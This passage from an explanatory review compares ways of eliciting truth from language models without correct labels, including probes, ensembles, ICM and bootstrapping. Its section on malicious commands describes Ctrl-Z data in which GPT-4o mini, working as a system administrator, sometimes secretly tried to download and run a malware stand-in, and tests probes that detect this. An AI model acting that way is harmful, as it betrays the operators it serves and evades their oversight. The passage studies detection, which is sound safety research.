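The $\alpha$ term rewards variance, and the $\gamma$ term rewards opposite scores for the two answers. $V(w)$ measures how much the scores vary among paraphrases of the same text, so the $\beta$ term penalises directions that respond to wording. The $\kappa$ term uses labels through $m$, the mean-difference direction computed from trusted examples. All four weights must be nonnegative.

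Every term is quadratic in $w$, so $J(w) = w^\top A w$ for some symmetric matrix $A$. To maximise this while keeping the length of $w$ at 1, we set the gradient of $w^\top A w - \lambda(w^\top w - 1)$ to zero:

$$2Aw - 2\lambda w = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad Aw = \lambda w.$$

Every candidate is therefore an eigenvector of $A$. Its value of $J$ is $w^\top A w = \lambda w^\top w = \lambda$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

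With one wording per question, some choices of the weights give familiar methods.

| Weights | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only $\kappa$ above zero | Mean difference |
| $\alpha = \gamma$, the others zero | Pair-difference PCA |
| Only $\gamma$ above zero | Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method (difference version) |

The first row holds because $(w \cdot m)^2$ is largest when $w$ is parallel to $m$. The second row is the variance identity for $X - Y$. Squaring $w \cdot m$ discards the sign that the labels supplied, so the team has to use labelled examples again afterwards to decide which end of the axis means "true".

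The two-feature model, where the rival feature has three times the amplitude of truth, illustrates the effect of mixing these terms. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and correct labels, $m$ equals $u$, the truth direction. The objective is then $1.25 + \kappa$ along $u$ and 9.25 along the rival direction $v$, so VINC-S switches abruptly from $v$ to $u$ as $\kappa$ rises past 8. If 30% of the labels flip at random, $m$ shrinks to $0.4u$ and the switch happens at $\kappa = 50$. A researcher without correct answers for the new questions would have no obvious way to choose between $\kappa = 5$ and $\kappa = 50$.

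Errors that follow the rival are worse. When the labeller copies the rival on 20% of pairs, the mean difference is $0.8u + 0.6v$, which is only 51% accurate. Raising $\kappa$ turns the VINC-S direction from $v$ towards this vector but never past it, so in this case combining variance with the labels can't improve on the labels alone.

Paraphrase invariance can help against a different kind of rival signal, one that depends on the prompt's wording. Mixed prompt templates made CCS and PCA almost useless on Mistral 7B, and penalizing scores that change with wording addresses that problem directly. The penalty does nothing against signals such as a common misconception, which stays the same however someone phrases the question.

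### Results on the quirky models

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. At the layer that Mallen and colleagues' rule selects, all the settings worked about equally well as long as they included the variance term. The team therefore also averaged over all layers, which separated the methods a little more. With a standard frame around the paraphrases, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, the mean difference 0.63 and pair-difference PCA 0.611. (These are lower than Mallen and colleagues' figures partly because an average over all layers includes many that nobody would choose.)

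The best settings beat the mean difference by only 0.018, and some of that margin is probably luck because they were chosen from a sweep over many combinations of weights. The team describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

The variance term was useful, although the team had suspected otherwise because it had no principled connection to truth. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. The supervision term helped somewhat, but no more than variance did. Negation consistency lowered the average over all layers, and adding variance made up for part of the drop.

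That last result seems to conflict with Schouten and Bloem, whose method keeps negation consistency and drops variance. But their large gains over PCA came from activations at the full stop, and PCA already worked well at the answer word, where VINC-S takes its activations. Another complication is that the quirky models' fine-tuning covered activations up to the end of the question, so the activations at an attached answer were unlike any from that training.

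### Easy labels and hard questions together

Earlier tests had mostly used balanced data with clear answers and no feature more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test combinations of labels and unlabelled structure. They assume that a researcher has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one.

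| Difficulty | Data | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Salient rival | School mathematics with an added cue | Pick the correct one of two solutions |
| Salient rival | LIAR, a set of political statements | Judge factual correctness |
| Salient rival | Civil Comments, from news sites | Judge one trait, such as sexual explicitness |
| Unbalanced data | School mathematics, 0% to 100% correct | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
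| Unbalanced data | Ctrl-Z, sequences of computer commands | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
| Unanswerable questions | School mathematics mixed with political opinions | Be confident only about the mathematics |

The team used Llama 3.1 8B for the rival features and the unbalanced mathematics, the 70B version for the unanswerable questions, and both for the commands. The easy labels came from comparing numbers to see which is larger. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in a preliminary test.

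One combined method trains a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The supervised loss should exclude directions that get the easy questions wrong, but it can exclude a direction only if the easy data varies along it. For example, if the easy questions are number comparisons, which have no political leaning, the probe could add a large component along a political direction without changing its answers to them. If the hard questions are political statements, that component would then lower the CCS loss because it is salient there.

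The other combined methods are ensembles, which add up the scores of many probes. The probes are either random directions or the first principal components of the pair differences, and the team used 128 or 256 of them. In the version that uses easy labels, each probe's weight depends on its AUROC on the easy data:

$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{e^{(\text{AUROC}_j - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(\text{AUROC}_k - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

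A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. Taken literally, the formula gives almost no weight to a probe with an AUROC of 0.1, though reversing it would be better. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so anyone using this rule would need to orient the components first.

We can use the two-feature model to work out when easy-label weighting succeeds. Suppose the ensemble contains only the components $u$ and $v$, with the correct signs, and the rival is independent of truth on the hard questions but may match the right answer more often than chance on the easy ones.

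| Easy pairs on which the rival is right | Weight on truth | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |

At 90%, truth has by far the larger weight, but the rival's scores are three times as large, so the rival still has slightly more influence on the total. Choosing the single best component would avoid this and give 98% in the first three rows. It would also need few labels, since 16 informative correct ones are enough for 128 components under the bound for choosing among candidates. Neither approach works in the last row, where the easy labels can't distinguish the two features.

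The ensembles without labels weight each new probe by consensus. The probe labels the training set and gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but it tends to favour the most salient feature. In the two-feature model, a random direction usually responds more to the rival feature than to truth. Once the rule matches the signs of many such probes, their rival components add up while their truth components partly cancel.

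### Political leaning instead of factual correctness

Canavan and colleagues added one cue at a time to the mathematics problems, each uncorrelated with the right answer. The sycophancy cue, a professor's answer that matched one of the two solutions at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The team attributes the larger effect of the professor's answer to its being the most salient of the three cues. The relative sizes of the effects fit that explanation, but the team did not measure the variance along each feature.

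The political statements needed no added cue because LIAR has separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly followed political stance. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA components still agreed more with the stance labels than with the correctness labels. This includes the probe trained only on easy labels, so correct training labels were not enough to prevent a probe from following stance.

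An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to determine whether many of these statements are true, which would leave their politics as the clearest difference between them. LIAR would then partly test whether the model has the relevant knowledge. This would still be a problem for anyone using these methods, since there was no sign from the probes that they were classifying statements by something other than truth.

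The ensembles' success on LIAR didn't carry over to Civil Comments. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting (which reuses the model's own answers as examples) followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Different methods were therefore the exceptions on the two datasets, and nobody could have predicted from unlabelled data which method to trust on each.

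The team also tried scaling the probes in the ensembles so that their scores all had the same variance. This should have stopped the most salient components from dominating, but it reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems with the sycophancy cue, perhaps because it also amplified the many components that contain mostly noise.

### Malicious commands

The Ctrl-Z data come from experiments in which GPT-4o mini worked as a system administrator. In some runs it carried out its task honestly, and in others it also tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues kept 3,438 sequences of ten commands, with about two safe sequences for each malicious one, and no task appeared in both the training and test data. They used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

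With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the probe trained on easy labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, and the share of safe sequences couldn't affect it because it was not trained on them. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data. A probe trained on number comparisons can apparently transfer to computer security, but two models are too few to establish how reliably.

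The unlabelled methods did poorly even with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), summarising the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would have barely distinguished them.

The data also contain a less obvious shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe that perfectly detected the weaker model's commands could rank those safe sequences as safer than every malicious one and score the remaining safe sequences the same as the malicious ones, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. Nothing indicates that the probes did this, but the shortcut means that even an AUROC near 0.8 would be weak evidence that a probe detects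 malice.

As a possible remedy for unbalanced data, the team suggests classifying the training examples roughly with a simple prompt and then resampling them. This would help little unless the classifier were very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 8 malicious sequences and 198 safe ones, so drawing equally from the flagged and unflagged groups would raise the malicious share from 1% to only about 2%. A 99% accurate classifier would raise the share to about 25%, but it would also make the probe largely unnecessary.

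### Questions without a right answer

A useful method should also give middling scores to questions that the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They measured relative confidence as

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

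where $G$ is the set of scores on mathematics, $P$ the set of scores on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their means. The ratio approaches 1 if all the political scores sit at the centre of the mathematics scores, and it is 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but none of the unlabelled, easy-label or combined methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the two means are equal, a ratio of 0.6 still leaves the political scores 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores.

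The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by dataset. Both members of a pair come from the same dataset, so the probe must have found a combination of dataset and answer word, much as the probes did with "Banana". An ensemble of PCA components weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions less well than other methods did. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

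Easy labels from number comparisons are a poor guide to uncertainty because every comparison has a definite answer. The supervised probe used as a ceiling was trained on different labels, including a target of 0.5 for political opinions. To supply those labels, a person must know which questions have no answer, and that may be as hard as answering the others.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining methods or using ensembles sometimes helps, but not reliably. They did not test weak-to-strong methods or methods that fine-tune the model, so it remains open whether noisy labels on the hard questions themselves would have worked better than correct labels on number comparisons. The noisy labels would at least have come from data in which the political rival varies.

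### Labels drawn from the model itself

Someone with no labels for the hard questions could also let the model produce them. Wen and colleagues call their way of doing this internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. For a labelled dataset $D$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

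Here $\alpha$ is a weight, usually starting at 50, and $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. To compute each probability, the model reads the other examples and their labels in its prompt, then predicts the missing label. The penalty matters because giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable. Without the penalty, this nearly always happened on Alpaca, the comparisons of assistant answers.

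The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates $U$. It keeps the new label if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the label with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on. For a drop of 5, that probability is 61% at the initial temperature of 10 and about 2% after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore undo early mistakes, and even eight wrong starting labels caused only a moderate loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA.

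This last result points to an advantage over CCS. Unlike the CCS loss, the ICM score changes if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere, because the model has learned what the words mean. An example from Wen and colleagues includes the statements that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. Either could be true without breaking logical consistency, but the model assigns a higher probability to the first being true. The pretrained model thus supplies the information about which side is true, which an unlabelled probe has to get from outside.

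The table compares CCS with Llama 3 models fine-tuned on either ICM's labels or external labels. The external labels are correct for mathematics and TruthfulQA, but each Alpaca label comes from a single human annotator.

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
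| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

On the first two benchmarks, ICM performs nearly as well as training on correct labels, and on the third it outperforms training on the annotators' labels. Part of its lead over CCS presumably comes from fine-tuning.

ICM fails when the concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in how the model judges poems singles out the sun. Without labels the task was arguably impossible, since the instructions never mentioned the preference. A few labels would probably have revealed it, but an unlabelled method cannot use them.

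The researchers also compared ICM's labels with correct labels they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's labels worked much better as examples in a prompt. This looks like the opposite of the weak-to-strong result on science questions, where random errors did less harm than systematic ones. The results may differ because of how the labels are used. A probe fitted to thousands of labels can average out random errors, but a prompt holds far fewer examples (160 for Alpaca), and the model has to infer a single concept that explains them. Errors that follow the model's own understanding make such a concept easier to infer, but they could also make a wrong concept look more convincing.

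Good labels still give better results than ICM on some tasks when there are enough of them. With 5,000 comparisons for training a reward model (a model that scores an assistant's answers), human labels worked better on average than ICM for Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models from 2025. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM worked slightly better.

### Bootstrapping with simpler rules

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM were responsible for its accuracy. The simplest baseline, putting examples with random labels in the prompt, alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Because random labels contain no information about the answers, much of the benefit of correctly labelled examples must come from showing the model the format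 and subject of the task.

Bootstrapping adds a feedback loop:

1. The model labels a random subset of the questions without any examples.
2. Eight of these predictions, half "true" and half "false", become the examples in a new prompt, which the model uses to label another subset.
3. The new predictions become the examples in a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 of them.

After each round, the researchers also enforced logical consistency. For example, if two solutions to a sum gave different answers, only the higher-scoring one could be true. This combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap for prompting and 91% to 99% of the gap for fine-tuning, without ICM's explicit search for mutually predictable labels.

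Bootstrapping also takes much less computation than ICM. Each step of ICM recomputes a prediction for every example labelled so far, so labelling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 runs of the model. This took hours on four high-end GPUs with Llama 3.1 70B, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the official code and settings that its developers confirmed, but label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop the search.

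They also found that the TruthfulQA experiments leak information about the right answers. The consistency rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels match. If four cities are all wrong answers to a question, for example, the rule requires all four to be labelled true or all four to be labelled false, so labelling one correctly determines the other three. ICM's 28-point lead over CCS on TruthfulQA is therefore less impressive than its leads on the other two benchmarks.

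How well bootstrapping works also depends on the amount of training data. With about 2,000 examples, it did nearly as well as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the unlabelled methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. The researchers think a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while labels from the model can only bring out what it has already learned. A probe on frozen activations has a similar limit.

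In an appendix, the researchers applied the idea to activations by testing an unlabelled probe inspired by ICM's mutual predictability. It was about as accurate as CCS and often close to a supervised probe. In hindsight, this did not surprise them much, because a linear probe can easily predict labels from one another when a wide gap separates the two groups along some direction, and the confidence loss in CCS already rewards such gaps. Mutual predictability in activation space is therefore likely to favour salient features too.

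### Labels against the model's prior

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), methods that take labels from the model are still supervised by the pretrained model's prior. This prior is the probability that the model gives to each complete set of answers before seeing any labels for the task. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of this probability. To calculate it, the model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a closely related quantity, but predicts each label from all the others.

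Their theory includes labels as well. Given $N$ labels, it selects the set of answers that maximises

$$\text{share of labels matched} - \sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior (the coherence with its sign reversed) and $\delta$ is the chance that the resulting guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available in practice, though they did not compare it directly with other forms of regularisation.

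With this formula, we can calculate how many labels it takes to overrule a model's preference. Suppose the right answers take 100 bits to describe and a common misconception takes only 60, because it appears more often in human text. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 correct labels, the penalty is 0.32 for the right answers and 0.25 for the misconception, so the right answers win only if the misconception contradicts more than 7% of the labels. With 10,000 labels, the threshold falls to about 2.2%. But if the labels cover only easy questions, on which the misconception is right, it contradicts none of them and wins no matter how many labels there are.
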